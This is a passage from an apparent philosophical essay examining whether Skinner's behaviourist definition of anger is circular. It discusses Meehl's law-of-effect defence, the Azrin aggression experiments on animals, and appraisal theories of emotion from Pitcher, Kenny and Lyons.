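The complaint may instead be that the explanation is empty, as Skinner said of explaining a man's blows by his anger. This charge mostly doesn't apply to Skinner himself, because he refuses to give explanations of that kind. Verplanck, in *Burrhus F. Skinner*, quotes him as saying that his system "confines itself to description rather than explanation" and that its terms merely bring together groups of observations. But Skinner also claims that damage reinforces an angry organism. If "angry" means only "in a state in which damage reinforces", that claim is true by definition. It is informative only if he can identify anger in some other way, such as by whether the organism was recently restrained.

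Someone may also object that the classification is arbitrary, but a definition can be arbitrary without being circular. *Explicating Emotions* (Scarantino 2005) describes a clear example, the theory of emotion held by John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism. Watson recognised three emotions in newborn babies and defined each by a list of stimuli and a list of responses. The stimulus for rage was restraint of the body, and the responses included stiffening, screaming, briefly ceasing to breathe, and going red and then blue in the face. This definition isn't circular, because a nurse who had never heard the word "rage" could see that someone was holding the baby's arms and hear the baby scream.

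Watson could give complete lists of stimuli and behaviours because he assumed that only a few things produce emotion in a newborn baby. He supposed that all adult emotions develop by conditioning from rage, fear and love. Scarantino finds this very unconvincing, since it is a mystery how guilt or awe could come from those three. Skinner was describing adults, and he left both lists open. That is more realistic, because almost anything can anger somebody and an angry person may do almost anything. But it also makes the definition circular, because only the word "anger" determines what may be added to either list.

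Scarantino's main objection applies to closed lists as well as open ones. He argues that a sequence of stimulus and response does not show which emotion a person has. Someone may greet a friend with an apology out of guilt or shame, and may run away from another person out of hatred or unrequited love. The sequence also does not show that the person has any emotion, since most such sequences also occur without one. So anyone who defines rage by a list, as Watson did, still has to explain why the items on it count as rage. Duffy had similarly argued that psychologists were free to call "emotional" all the responses that some chosen part of the nervous system controls, but that the label would have no psychological value unless those responses had recognisable features in common.

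Skinner partly agreed that the everyday classification is arbitrary. He mentioned a person who can't write a letter because his pen is missing, one who can't open a door because it is bolted on the other side, and one who can't converse with someone who is totally deaf. All three are interrupted, but Skinner thought the effects might differ as much as the circumstances. He wrote that calling all these circumstances "frustrating conditions" and all the effects "rage" was "a misleading simplification". Likewise, a child lost in a crowd may end up in a state close to fear, rage or sorrow, depending on the circumstances. Skinner knew of no overall classification that would cover all such cases.

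These remarks are sensible, but they make his position harder to defend. If anger has no single class of causes or of responses, it is hard to see what unites the cases except our habit of using one word for them. Skinner's best candidate for what they have in common is damage.

### Whether damage breaks the circle

The definition is no longer circular if its first line defines angry behaviour as behaviour that damage reinforces, and its second defines angering conditions as those under which damage becomes reinforcing. Neither line depends on a prior understanding of "anger", because we can recognise signs of damage such as a broken window, a split lip or a cry of pain without first deciding whether anyone is angry. The new definition also excludes hunger, because food, not damage, reinforces eating, and it excludes hay fever and the lamps. Critics who attack only the original two lines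 are therefore attacking something weaker than Skinner's account.

The definition makes a definite claim, so it may be false. Surgeons, who cut people open without being angry with them, are not a counterexample, because the patient's recovery and the fee reinforce their cutting, and the damage does not. They would gladly use a treatment that left no wound. Surgery refutes only a cruder definition, on which any behaviour that does damage is angry.

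The boxer is a harder case. If he opens a cut over his opponent's eye, he aims there again. By Skinner's own test for reinforcers, the damage reinforces his punching, but he may bear his opponent no ill will. Skinner's defender can point to the angry man who exclaims "Good!" at any damage to his opponent. That man would enjoy hearing that his opponent's cellar had flooded, which the boxer has no reason to enjoy.

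That reply doesn't work for a hired attacker whose employer wants someone ruined and pays for each misfortune. The attacker is pleased when the victim breaks an arm, loses a job or has his car burnt, and he thinks up new ways to cause such harm. Yet he may have nothing against the victim. A defender of the definition will say that damage reinforces the attacker's behaviour only because he is paid for it, and will stop doing so when the payments stop. So the defender has to add to the definition that damage reinforces an angry person's behaviour even when it brings him nothing else.

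This definition is better, but it still counts too many cases as anger. A boy who pulls the wings off flies gets nothing from it except the damage, yet he need not be angry with them. An envious man may be delighted when his neighbour's new car breaks down. The natural next step is to require that a certain kind of event, such as restraint, criticism or a withheld reward, made the damage reinforcing. But events such as the neighbour's purchase of the car can also make damage reinforcing, through envy. The defender must exclude that purchase without saying that it causes envy rather than anger, and so must describe the events that cause anger without using the word "anger".

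This demand is fair to Skinner, who himself required psychologists to describe in physical terms whatever acts on an organism. He criticised those who avoid that work by guessing what a situation "means" to the organism. Restraint and withheld food meet the requirement fairly well, which is one reason experimenters like to use them. Insults do not obviously meet it, because a friend can say the same words in the same tone and be joking.

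Angry people who do no damage raise the opposite difficulty. Suppose a woman leaves the room after her brother insults her and doesn't telephone him for a month. Her silence may be a way of hurting him, which would fit the definition. But she may be keeping away because she is afraid of what she would say. Skinner could answer that she has a strong tendency to hurt her brother and a stronger tendency to avoid him, learned from earlier quarrels that ended badly. That may well be true, and if it is, the definition rightly counts her as angry.

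It is hard to tell whether a person is angry. Running away and hiding are on Skinner's list for fear, and Scarantino's examples add hatred and unrequited love. Skinner advises looking for "relatively unimportant responses which co-vary in that emotion", but an observer can do this only if he already knows which emotion he is looking for and which responses go with it. A defender of the definition might stretch "damage" to include silence. But if a month's silence is damage when a person is angry and tact when she is calm, we have to identify the anger before the damage, and the definition is circular again.

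### Evidence without a definition

Behaviour can still be evidence of anger. It only has to be more common among people who are angry than among people who are not, and this can be true whether or not anyone has defined anger.

Suppose a man is angry on 100 days out of 1,000. He slams a door on 30 of those days, and on 27 of the other 900 because of draughts or full hands. Without other information, the chance that he is angry today is 10 per cent. If he slams a door, the chance rises to about 53 per cent, because he is angry on 30 of the 57 days when he does so. The slam is good evidence of anger even though he is not angry on nearly half of those days, and the calculation does not require slamming doors to be part of what anger is.

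A critic can fairly ask who counted the angry days, and how. If the slamming were the only sign of anger, the count would be circular as well. But the man's wife also knows what happened to him at work, what he says about it, how he talks on the telephone and whether he apologises in the evening. Any of these may mislead her, but she can check one against another. Someone defining anger must also say what all these signs indicate.

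The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, in *Emotion In Man And Animal* (1946), treated recognising emotion as an inference of this sort. By "emotion" he meant certain states of the nervous system that observers infer from behaviour. He thought little was known about these states except that, by definition, they predispose a person or an animal to particular kinds of action. One ground for the inference is that the subject's behaviour departs from a more usual pattern. Skinner would have objected if Hebb had then explained the departure by the state he had inferred from it. But the inference also leads an observer to expect other things of the subject, and those expectations may turn out to be wrong.

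Franklin's letter, which calls his old friend Strahan an enemy, is a departure of this kind. A reader who cannot define anger can still infer from the letter that Franklin was angry, and can look in his later dealings with Strahan for signs that the inference was mistaken.

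## Whether the conditions and the behaviour can be identified separately

Behaviour analysts, the psychologists who continue Skinner's work, answer the charge of circularity by proposing to describe the conditions and the behaviour separately, both in physical terms, and then test by experiment whether the two go together. An experimenter might hold a rat still for thirty seconds with a known force and then count how often it bites a wooden rod. She can do this without deciding whether the rat is angry, so she can identify each half of the definition independently. She may also find that restraint makes no difference to the biting, which she could not have learned from a definition.

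The psychologist Paul Meehl worked out a reply of this kind in detail in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), though he was defending the idea of a reinforcer, not a definition of anger.

### Meehl's Martian

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect is roughly that animals come to repeat whatever has had satisfying results. Thorndike avoided mentioning pleasure, and called a state of affairs satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often does things to get it or keep it. Meehl quotes a 1947 review in which Leo Postman remarked that a critic could reduce this to "The animal does what it does because it does it." Postman admitted that the paraphrase was probably not quite fair, but he thought that experimenters who find out what satisfies an animal only by watching it learn cannot then cite the satisfaction as a cause of the learning.

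Meehl answered that "circular" has two ordinary senses and that neither applies to the law of effect. The definition of a reinforcer is not circular, because psychologists can explain "stimulus", "response" and "strengthen" without mentioning reinforcers. A proof is circular if it assumes what it is supposed to establish. Meehl pointed out that psychologists on both sides were still doing experiments to confirm or refute the law, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought it true by definition.

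He admitted that people still feel uneasy, and he thought this was because the law looks as though it could never fail. Whenever an animal does something, some change follows, if only in the sensations from its own muscles. If the animal then does the same thing more often, a psychologist can always pick one of these changes and call it the reinforcer.

To show that it could, Meehl imagined a scientist from Mars who has never needed or enjoyed anything, except perhaps knowledge, and who watches a rat run repeatedly through a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but eventually it turns right nearly every time. The Martian lists everything that happens only when the rat turns right. The rat gets nearer to a green wall, twists its body to the right, enters a box with knots in the wood, and ends up slightly closer to the North Pole and to a dynamo on the other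 side of the campus. It also finds a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these things systematically and discovers that only the seeds matter, and that their effect depends mainly on how long ago the rat last ate.

So far he knows only that the seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. He then tries them with other responses, such as pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles, and they strengthen those too. Other reinforcers also carry over from one response to others. He concludes that anything that strengthens one response will strengthen every response the species can learn. Meehl called this the Weak Law of Effect and explained that a stimulus would disprove it by strengthening one response but not another that the animal has already shown it can learn.

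Meehl allowed some exceptions. A starving cat, for example, could hardly learn to carry raw liver across a room and leave it in a box, even with food as the reward. Meehl thought that experimenters could identify the competing response in every such case. Without that condition, people could explain every failure by a competing response that nobody had observed, and the law would again be impossible to refute.

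The definition of a reinforcer would not be circular even if nothing carried over from one response to another. The Martian would then have a long list of separate facts about mazes, levers and chains. The word "reinforcer" is useful because effects do carry over, so someone who has tested a food on one response can predict what it will do to others.

Meehl thought it irrational for a critic to demand that the definition give a way of knowing in advance which things will turn out to be reinforcers. Physicists define force as what accelerates a mass, but Oersted had to discover that an electric current in a wire would move a compass needle, because nobody could have worked that out from the definition.

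### The same steps for anger

Meehl did not discuss anger, but his argument transfers to it quite easily. His Martian finds that food and fasting belong together, because food has little effect on a rat that has just eaten, whereas neither is tied to any particular response. Skinner's comparison of anger with hunger has the same form, with provocation in the place of the fast and damage in the place of the seeds. A Martian who had never heard of anger could therefore proceed as follows:

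1. He looks for events, such as restraint or a blow, after which animals bite or strike more than they did before.
2. He arranges for some harmless response, such as pulling a chain, to give the animal something to damage, and checks whether it pulls the chain more often after one of these events than at other times.
3. He repeats the test with other responses and other events, to see how far the result carries over.

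If all this succeeds, he will no longer depend on two definitions that explain angry behaviour and angering conditions only through each other. He can invent a word for the animal's condition, such as *provoked*, and use it to make predictions that could be wrong. For example, a blow might make animals bite whatever is in front of them but not make them work for something to bite. Or a chance to do damage might strengthen chain-pulling but not lever-pressing, although the animal can learn both.

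He need not claim that animals attack *only* after such events. A cat kills mice for food, and a guard dog may bite because someone trained it to. Meehl similarly separated the Weak Law from what he called the Strong Law of Effect, the claim that learning never strengthens a response without a reinforcer of this general kind. Psychologists were still arguing about the Strong Law in 1950, but the definition of a reinforcer did not depend on it.

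### Shocks and missing food

In their 1941 experiment on anxiety, Estes and Skinner had already measured an emotion in this way, by how much a tone that signalled shock slowed rats' responses for food. Suppose a rat normally presses a lever 30 times in three minutes, but only 6 times during three minutes of the tone. Anyone with a clock and a counter can establish that its rate has fallen by 80 per cent.

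Pérez-Almonacid quotes Estes and Skinner's definition, in which anxiety is a response to a stimulus that "has been followed by a disturbing stimulus". The disturbing stimulus in their experiment was an electric shock, which an experimenter can specify without using any emotion word, so we don't have to know what makes rats anxious before we can identify it. The design is a good model for research on anger, but it did not test Skinner's claim about damage, because the experiment measured how much the rats slowed down and not what they would do for a chance to hurt something.

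In *Reflexive Fighting in Response to Aversive Stimulation* (1962), Ulrich and Azrin studied behaviour closer to anger. They gave electric shocks to pairs of rats, and the rats fought. As the title indicates, Ulrich and Azrin regarded the fighting as a reflex that the shock triggers, much as an onion triggers tears.

Nathan Azrin and other colleagues then gave shocks to squirrel monkeys. *Pain-aggression toward inanimate objects* (Azrin, Hutchinson and Sallery, 1964) reports that the shocked monkeys attacked other monkeys, rats and mice, and also a stuffed doll and even a ball. The lifeless targets let the experimenters measure attack without a victim that fought back or ran away. Stronger shocks made the monkeys more likely to attack and made their attacks last longer.

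Provocations other than electric shock can also produce attack. In *Elicitation of aggression by a physical blow*, Azrin, Hake and Hutchinson (1965) briefly pinched monkeys' tails near a cloth-covered ball, and the monkeys attacked the ball more when the pinches were harder. They also cited earlier findings that intense heat produces attack. Meehl was looking for findings that carry over in this way, though here they carry over from one provocation to another and not from one response to another. A Martian who had seen the effects of shocks and heat might have predicted the effect of a pinch, and that prediction could have turned out to be false.

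These events are all painful, but Skinner had also listed a painless one, the failure to receive an accustomed reinforcer. Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake (1966), in *Extinction-induced aggression*, tested it on pigeons. They trained the birds to peck a key, alternating periods with food and periods without. When the food stopped, the pigeons attacked another pigeon nearby, and some attacked a stuffed model. The birds attacked longer if they had received food many times, and less as time passed since the last food.

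Much of the experiment aimed to exclude other explanations. The pigeons might have learned to fight by competing with other pigeons for food, but birds raised in isolation also attacked. Food might by chance have arrived just after an attack and so strengthened attacking, but the experimenters found no sign of this. Birds that had eaten their fill beforehand attacked less. Stopping the food led to attacks only when the birds had eaten it, not when they had only seen and heard it arrive.

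Skinner treated the loss of an accustomed reinforcer as a special case of restraint, in which something interferes with what the animal is doing. One result complicates this account, because the pigeons attacked after the last food delivery whether or not they had needed to peck for it. The attacks therefore did not depend on interrupting a run of pecking, although Skinner could say that the experimenters had interrupted the birds' eating. Azrin and colleagues concluded that the change from food to no food is unpleasant for a pigeon and produces aggression. Looking back on the paper in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Azrin (1981) again wrote of "physical aggression" and how it related to factors such as the number of feedings and the birds' social history.

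### Monkeys that work for something to attack

The fighting rats and the attacking pigeons do not show that damage is reinforcing. A person with hay fever sneezes at pollen, but nobody thinks he would work for a chance to sneeze. To show that attack or its results are reinforcing, an experimenter has to test whether an animal will perform some other action to get them.

Azrin, Hutchinson and McLaughlin did this in *The opportunity for aggression as an operant reinforcer during aversive stimulation* (1965), twelve years after Skinner published his claim. Each squirrel monkey sat in a restraining chair with a chain in front of it. If it pulled the chain, it got a rubber ball to bite for two seconds. The monkeys rarely or never pulled the chain until the experimenters began to shock their tails, and then they pulled it much more often.

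Shocks make monkeys restless, and a restless monkey might pull at anything within reach. To test this explanation, the experimenters continued the shocks but stopped supplying the ball. Chain-pulling fell almost to nothing, recovered when they brought the ball back, and declined when they removed it again. By Skinner's own test, then, a chance to attack is a reinforcer for a monkey in pain but only a weak one otherwise, so the shocks make the ball reinforcing just as fasting makes the sunflower seeds reinforcing.

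Unlike the experiments on fighting rats and attacking pigeons, this one tests Skinner's claim about damage, and it supports part of the claim. Skinner wrote that damage "inflicted upon another" reinforces an angry organism. A rubber ball is not another organism, and two seconds of biting may leave it undamaged. The monkeys may have been working for the biting itself, as a man having a bullet removed might want a leather strap to bite without wanting to damage it. An experimenter could test this with two balls, one of which squealed or came apart when bitten. If shocked monkeys worked harder for that ball and calm monkeys did not, damage would be part of what reinforced the shocked monkeys. A better test would have the chain produce another monkey's cry of pain and nothing to bite, which would match Skinner's example of an angry employee who enjoys a boxing match without hitting anybody.

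The restraining chair raises a further difficulty, because Skinner's first example of an operation that may generate rage was continued physical restraint. These monkeys were restrained the whole time, yet without shocks they did almost nothing to get the ball. Perhaps they had grown used to the chair, or the restraint was too gentle. Skinner said only that restraint "may" have this effect. But if that "may" can be used to explain away every failure, no evidence could refute the claim about restraint, just as none could refute the law of effect if its defenders could always appeal to unseen competing responses.

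It is also unclear how far the result extends to animals that have stopped receiving food. *An Experimental Investigation of the Relationship Between Fixed Ratio Schedules*, a University of Cape Town thesis, examined whether pigeons persist longer at an unrewarded task if they have a bird to attack. The experimenter stopped the food for forty minutes, which were divided into ten-minute periods with and without a target bird. The opportunity to attack made no difference to pigeons that had been fed after every 20 responses, but those that had been fed after every 80 persisted longer when they could attack. Saying that the birds on the harder schedule were more frustrated only redescribes this result, unless there is some other measure of frustration.

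### From attack to anger

If further experiments removed all these doubts and showed that many kinds of animal will reliably work for a chance to do damage after shocks, pinches and missed meals, the behaviour analyst would have a lawful link between certain conditions and a certain group of responses. Whether to call the animals angry would still be a separate question, since an injured dog that snaps at the vet is not necessarily angry with her. In summarising their experiments, Azrin and his colleagues generally wrote of attack and aggression. Someone else might describe the same behaviour as defence, or simply as what animals do when they are in pain.

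There is some evidence that the attacks are defensive. In *Attack, Avoidance, and Escape Reactions to Aversive Shock*, Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake (1967) gave animals a way to escape the shock, and the animals stopped attacking once they could escape successfully. Attacking slowed their escape only at the start, when it kept them from learning the way out. When the experimenters let a bite prevent the shock, the animals were unusually quick to learn to bite. The absence of shock reinforced those bites, regardless of any damage they did.

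Skinner describes a frightened man as tending to run away and an angry man as tending to strike, but the same shock made animals more likely to do both, so we cannot use his descriptions to decide which emotion they had. We could say that they were afraid, that they were angry until they found the exit, or that they were both at once, and measuring every bite and every escape would not show which is correct.

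Skinner's followers might reply that the question does not need settling, and they could use an argument from Meehl. He conceded that even the most sophisticated psychologists probably pictured pleasure when they talked about rewards. He saw no harm in this so long as the picture only helped them decide what to try and did not enter into their definitions or their reasons for accepting a law. By the same reasoning, an experimenter may choose to study shocks and missing food because they make people angry, provided he concludes only that they lead to attack.

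That is a good defence of the experiments, but not of the definition of anger. Psychologists could give the technical term "reinforcer" whatever meaning proved useful, but "anger" already had a meaning, and someone who concludes from the chain-pulling that the monkey was *angry* is relying on it. If he proposes instead to use the word for any state in which attack is reinforcing, he has made a decision about terminology, but he has not discovered that this state is what the rest of us have been calling anger. Barrett's complaint about scientists who call it fear when rats freeze at a tone applies equally to calling it anger when monkeys bite a ball.

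Skinner recognised part of the problem when he conceded, in a sentence that Pérez-Almonacid quotes, that anger may not be reducible to one class of responses or explained by one set of operations. This makes Meehl's argument harder to use, because the word "reinforcer" was justified by the fact that what the Martian learned about one response carried over to others. If the anger that follows a blow differs from the anger that follows a missed meal, an experimenter who has studied one cannot safely make predictions about the other. He will have several sound laws, but he could state all of them without the word "anger".

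These experiments don't show how much the concession matters. Monkeys in pain worked for a ball, and hungry pigeons attacked their neighbours, but the two experiments differ in species, provocation and method. To find out, someone would have to provoke the same animals in several ways and see whether they then worked for the same things. If they did, damage might be the common factor, as Skinner thought, even though the provocations varied.

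Another option is to accept that anger divides into several kinds and label each one separately. Pérez-Almonacid attributes such a proposal to Scarantino, who would distinguish scientific categories such as "anger-x" and "anger-y", most of whose members are also anger in the ordinary sense. Pérez-Almonacid objects that the ordinary category is vague and varies between languages, so any category defined as part of it will also be vague. He cites reports that Tahitians have 46 terms for talking about anger and that some African languages use one word for both anger and sadness. The objection fails against the laws themselves, because "biting within ten seconds of a shock" has clear limits in any language, but it succeeds against the further claim that such biting is a kind of anger.

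From 1945 onwards, as Pérez-Almonacid explains, Skinner also treated everyday psychological words as behaviour and asked under what conditions people say them. An experimenter could apply this to "angry" by showing observers many scenes, varying what happens to the person or animal and how it reacts, and recording when the observers use the word. She could measure the events, the reactions and the observers' speech separately, so the procedure would not be circular.

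She would learn what leads people to attribute anger, which is not quite the same as learning when the attribution is correct. Observers who read Franklin's letter, for example, might all call him angry even though he was calm. Her results would also depend on how she described the scenes. Suppose that observers watch one man shove another, and call the second man angry if they believe he took the shove as deliberate but not if they believe he took it as an accident. The force of the shove is the same in both cases, so a list of conditions in physical terms would omit what the observers based their judgement on.

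## Anger as a response to a perceived wrong

Suppose a firm sends two clerks the same letter, telling them that their jobs will end in a month. Ruth has worked there for twenty years, and her manager had promised that her job was safe. Joan was about to resign and start a business, and now she will leave with a severance payment. Ruth is furious and Joan is delighted. The same person can also react differently at different times. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who finds losing her job exciting when she is young and frightening several years later.

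A follower of Skinner can correctly say that the two clerks have different histories, but Ruth's history matters because of how it leads her to see the letter. If she had forgotten the promise, or had never believed it, the same letter might only have saddened her. The simplest description of the difference is that Ruth thinks the firm has wronged her and Joan does not. Many philosophers and psychologists therefore add a third item to the stimulus and the response, the subject's own *evaluation* of the situation. Psychologists call the process appraisal.

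Evaluation also helps explain why events with no physical feature in common can produce the same emotion. The psychologists Ira Roseman and Craig Smith, quoted in the encyclopedia, list a parent's death, a rejection from medical school and the crash of a hard drive among the things that sadden people. Likewise, a man who shouts at a referee for blowing a whistle and at his brother for making a joke may think that both have treated him unfairly.

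### Why a feeling is not enough

The philosopher George Pitcher (1965) argued in *Emotion* that no sensation could be what makes a state anger, because people are angry *with* someone or *about* something, whereas a pain or a tickle is not about anything. If he is right, Skinner's definition cannot be completed by adding that a special sensation of anger must accompany the behaviour.

Someone who holds that emotions are sensations might say that a mental image directs the feeling towards its target. Pitcher objected with the example of Smith, who learns from a letter that his father has brutally struck his mother. Smith probably pictures his mother in tears, yet he is angry with his father. The defender might reply that Smith *believes* his anger is directed at his father. Pitcher answered that this is circular, because we can't understand that belief until we know what it is for anger to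 be directed at somebody, which is what the defender was supposed to explain.

Pitcher also pointed out that people have reasons, good or bad, for their anger but not for an itch. If a man gets a headache because he foolishly believes that he has lost his fortune, his belief is unreasonable but his headache isn't. Anger itself can be unreasonable, as when someone is angry with a child for breaking a vase that a banging shutter obviously knocked over. Pitcher added that anger usually goes away when we learn that what someone did was entirely justified, which he thought the sensation theory could not easily explain. That argument is weaker, since if a belief can cause a headache, a change of belief can presumably relieve one.

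Pitcher also thought that anger could occur without the usual sensations. In one example, an interviewer insults a young man who badly wants a job. The young man's voice turns icy, but he is concentrating so hard on making a good impression that he neither notices his tone nor feels angry. Pitcher was inclined to call him angry anyway, though he admitted that the case was odd.

### What an angry person thinks

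A judgement can be about something, even if a sensation can't. The philosopher Robert Solomon, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that anger consists in "my judging that I have been insulted and offended". Martha Nussbaum holds that an angry person believes that somebody has willingly done serious damage to her or someone close to her, and that it would be right to punish him. If anger depends on these beliefs, it should change when they do. If Ruth finds out that her manager fought to keep her and head office overruled him, her anger should shift from him to head office. If she learns that the letter was a clerical error, her anger should fade.

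Roseman's 1984 theory does without beliefs of this kind. In it, people appraise an event in five respects:

- whether it concerns something they want or something they want to avoid
- whether it suits their wishes
- how certain it is
- whether they are in a strong or a weak position
- whether they, someone else or mere circumstances caused it

Different combinations of answers produce fourteen emotions. Anger and regret differ only in who caused the event, so Ruth would feel regret if she thought she had lost the job through her own carelessness. Roseman also held that a man robbed at gunpoint feels dislike rather than anger, because he is in a weak position. This is hard to believe, since people are often furious about things they can't prevent. But he was surely right that appraisal needn't be deliberate. Someone who gets a glass of water in the face can usually tell an accident from an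 insult without stopping to think.

Anthony Kenny argued in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963) that each emotion has a fitting kind of object, and that this is part of what the emotion is. Alex Sager, reviewing a later edition of the book, gives the examples of shame at our own acts and resentment towards cheats. If a lottery winner says her winnings make her sad, we want an explanation, perhaps that she has joined a cult that hates wealth. Similarly, if Joan said the severance payment made her angry, we would want to know what was wrong with it. She might answer that the firm was trying to buy her silence.

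The *formal object* of an emotion is the general description that its particular objects have to fit. In *The objects of emotions*, a later chapter of his book *Emotion*, Lyons argues that the formal object limits what the particular objects can be. If the formal object of anger is a wrong, Ruth can be angry about anything she sees as a wrong, and the letter is the particular object of her anger.

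### Objects and causes

Kenny distinguished the object of an emotion from its cause. In Sager's illustration, a girl is terrified of a clown at her birthday party (the object) because she has seen a horror film on television (the cause). The distinction matters for Skinner's account because his emotional operations are causes, and someone who knows only what caused an emotion may not know its object.

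Ellis (1970), in *Causes and Objects of Emotions*, criticised Kenny's test for telling the object of an emotion from its cause. For a sentence such as "she is angry because the firm broke its promise", Kenny asked whether it could be true if she did not know or believe that the firm had broken its promise. If it could not, the broken promise is the object of her anger. Otherwise, it is the cause. The test gives the right answer for a man who is melancholy because of liver trouble he knows nothing about, since the liver trouble is only a cause.

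Ellis's counterexample to Kenny's test is a war leader who hears that his generals' incompetence has lost another position. Hours later he flies into a rage at his secretary for standing about. Someone consoles the secretary by saying that the generals' incompetence has made the leader short-tempered. That explanation gives a cause, but it would be false if the leader did not believe his generals were incompetent, so Kenny's test would class their incompetence as the object of his anger.

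In another version of the story, the leader shouts at the secretary as soon as he hears the news. Ellis thought we could say either that he was angry with the secretary or that he was angry about the generals and took it out on the secretary, and that nothing would decide between the two descriptions. The same problem arises with Skinner's employee, who kicks the cat after his boss criticises him.

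The objection defeats Kenny's test, but the distinction still holds in clearer cases, as Ellis himself allowed. Daniel Shargel raises a more radical doubt, arguing that any state of fear makes everything that looks dangerous seem more dangerous. He thinks fear often looks more selective because we attribute an object to it and then suppress the effects that don't fit. If anger works the same way, the employee is at first ready to lash out at almost anything, and he spares the cat only if he decides he is angry with his boss. His evaluation would then direct his anger but would not have produced it.

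### Lyons's theory and the circle

Lyons held that evaluation does produce emotion. In *The causal–evaluative theory of emotions* (1980), another chapter of his book, he set out a theory of emotions as people undergo them at a particular time. His definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is that an emotional state is "a physiologically abnormal state" that the person's evaluation of the situation causes. In Ruth's case the steps would be as follows:

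1. She reads the letter and judges that the firm has wronged her.
2. This judgement disturbs her body, so that she flushes and her heart pounds.
3. The judgement also makes her want something, such as to have the manager answer for what he did.
4. Because of this desire she marches into his office.

Lyons called the link between evaluation, desire and behaviour both rational and causal. Ruth's judgement causes her to want redress and also makes sense of her wanting it. Her evaluation determines which emotion she has, so Lyons can accept Skinner's point that fear and anger may produce much the same sweating. The bodily change distinguishes Ruth today from Ruth in ten years' time, when she may calmly judge that the firm wronged her. Nussbaum would not require a bodily change. She says that quite low blood pressure throughout her own grief would be no reason to deny that she was grieving.

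With evaluation added, the two lines of Skinner's definition become:

1. An angering situation, for a particular person, is one that she takes to be a wrong done to her or to someone she cares about.
2. Angry behaviour is behaviour that results from this evaluation, through a desire such as the desire to punish the wrongdoer.

The second line depends on the first, but not vice versa. We can explain what a wrong is by citing broken promises, thefts and lies, without mentioning what angry people do. This requires that "wrong" not just mean "the sort of thing that makes people angry", and it doesn't seem to, since a reader can see that a theft reported in the newspaper was wrong without being angry about it.

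The new definition also handles the cases that were problems for defining anger by damage. The boy who pulls the wings off flies doesn't think they wronged him, and the envious man need not think his neighbour did wrong by buying a car, so neither has to count as angry. The woman who doesn't telephone her brother for a month is acting angrily if she is silent because she thinks he wronged her, whether or not silence is a kind of damage.

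The man who shouts at his lawnmower is harder to explain as responding to a perceived wrong, because he knows the lawnmower has not wronged him. Pitcher dealt with such cases by claiming only that emotions characteristically include evaluations, not that all of them do. An irrational fear counts as fear because it resembles ordinary fear in other respects, and the same may be true of anger at a lawnmower.

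But Pitcher's own use of "evaluation" would make the definition circular again. He applied the word to behaviour and inclinations to behave, as well as to judgements. If one man slaps another, the second may strike back without judging anything, and Pitcher counted this response as a negative evaluation of the slap. A defender of the two lines can't accept this use, because if an angry blow can itself be the evaluation, we have to recognise angry behaviour before we can recognise an angering situation. Lyons avoids this by treating the behaviour as a result of the evaluation.

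### What behaviour shows about an evaluation

Anyone who distinguishes the two has to explain how we find out what Ruth's evaluation is. In 1957 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach independently pointed out a difficulty in finding out what someone believes, and it applies to evaluations as well.

Ryle wrote that a gardener who expects rain leaves his watering can in the shed and keeps his coat handy. Geach objected, in a passage U. T. Place quotes in a chapter on Ryle, that this behaviour shows an expectation of rain only if we assume that the gardener wants the garden to do well, since a disgruntled servant might want it ruined. Geach's other example was Dr Johnson, who did penance in the marketplace at Uttoxeter and may have stood there bareheaded waiting for a threatened shower. Nobody could tell from his standing there that he expected rain unless they knew that he wanted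 to do penance.

The effect of a desire on behaviour also depends on belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism points out that someone who wants to stay dry will carry an umbrella only if he believes that it may rain. So we can't define either the belief or the desire by the behaviour without mentioning the other.

Now suppose Ruth thinks her manager has treated her disgracefully, but she thanks him warmly and shakes his hand because she wants a reference and believes he will write it. Joan shouts at him and slams the door because she believes a show of outrage will get her a larger payment. An observer who didn't know what either woman wanted would probably conclude that Joan was the angry one.

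Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, showed how hard it is to repair a behavioural definition. He chose expectation because he thought it the state most likely to have such a definition. Suppose that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station. We might say that he is in a bodily state that meeting her there would fulfil and not meeting her would disrupt. But he might meet her and take her for someone else, so we have to add that he *recognises* her. He might go to the station thinking it is the bus terminal and be surprised to find her there, so we have to add what he *believes* about where he is. If he isn't concerned about her and soon leaves, he may not be disappointed, so we have to add that he *looks for* her. Each addition uses a psychological term of the kind the definition was meant to replace.

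The same problem arises if we try to define Ruth's evaluation. We might say that she takes the letter as a wrong if an apology would calm her. But an apology would calm her only if she recognised it as one, believed it was sincere and did not want compensation more.

### Whether a larger circle is any better

Lyons's definition therefore avoids the circularity of defining angering situations and angry behaviour in terms of each other. But it relies on the idea of an evaluation, and a behaviourist who tries to define evaluations by behaviour ends up in a larger circle that includes beliefs and desires. Lyons avoids this larger circle only because he doesn't define evaluations by behaviour, so he needs another account of what they are.

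Place did not think the Chisholm-Geach difficulty refuted the view that beliefs and desires are dispositions to behave. He compared the difficulty with Ohm's law, on which the current through a wire equals the voltage divided by the resistance. Nobody can predict the current from the voltage or the resistance alone, but this is no objection to either concept.

To extend his comparison, suppose we have two batteries and two wires and can measure only currents. The first battery sends 3 amps through the copper wire and 2 amps through the iron one. The second sends 6 amps through the copper wire. If the law is right and the resistance inside the batteries is negligible, the second battery must send 4 amps through the iron wire. We can test this without measuring voltage or resistance separately.

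We can test claims about Ruth in a similar way by varying what she believes and needs. Suppose we think she sees the lay-off as a wrong and is polite to her manager only because she wants a reference. Unlike the two original lines, this account predicts that she will become less polite once she has the reference. It also predicts that if she learns head office made the decision, she will forgive him and complain to head office. If she stays just as friendly to everybody in each case, we were probably wrong about her.

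The larger circle is better for this reason, but only if we commit ourselves in advance. Otherwise, if Ruth stays friendly, we can always suppose that she has some further desire, such as to seem dignified. Even tests fixed in advance may leave alternatives open. A woman who did not feel wronged but wanted above all to appear so might act exactly as Ruth does, just as doubling every voltage and every resistance in a circuit would leave all the currents the same. The tests can make one attribution much more likely than another, but they do not define anger in terms of behaviour. Some philosophers accept that no mental state can be defined separately and try to define several together.

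### Infants and animals

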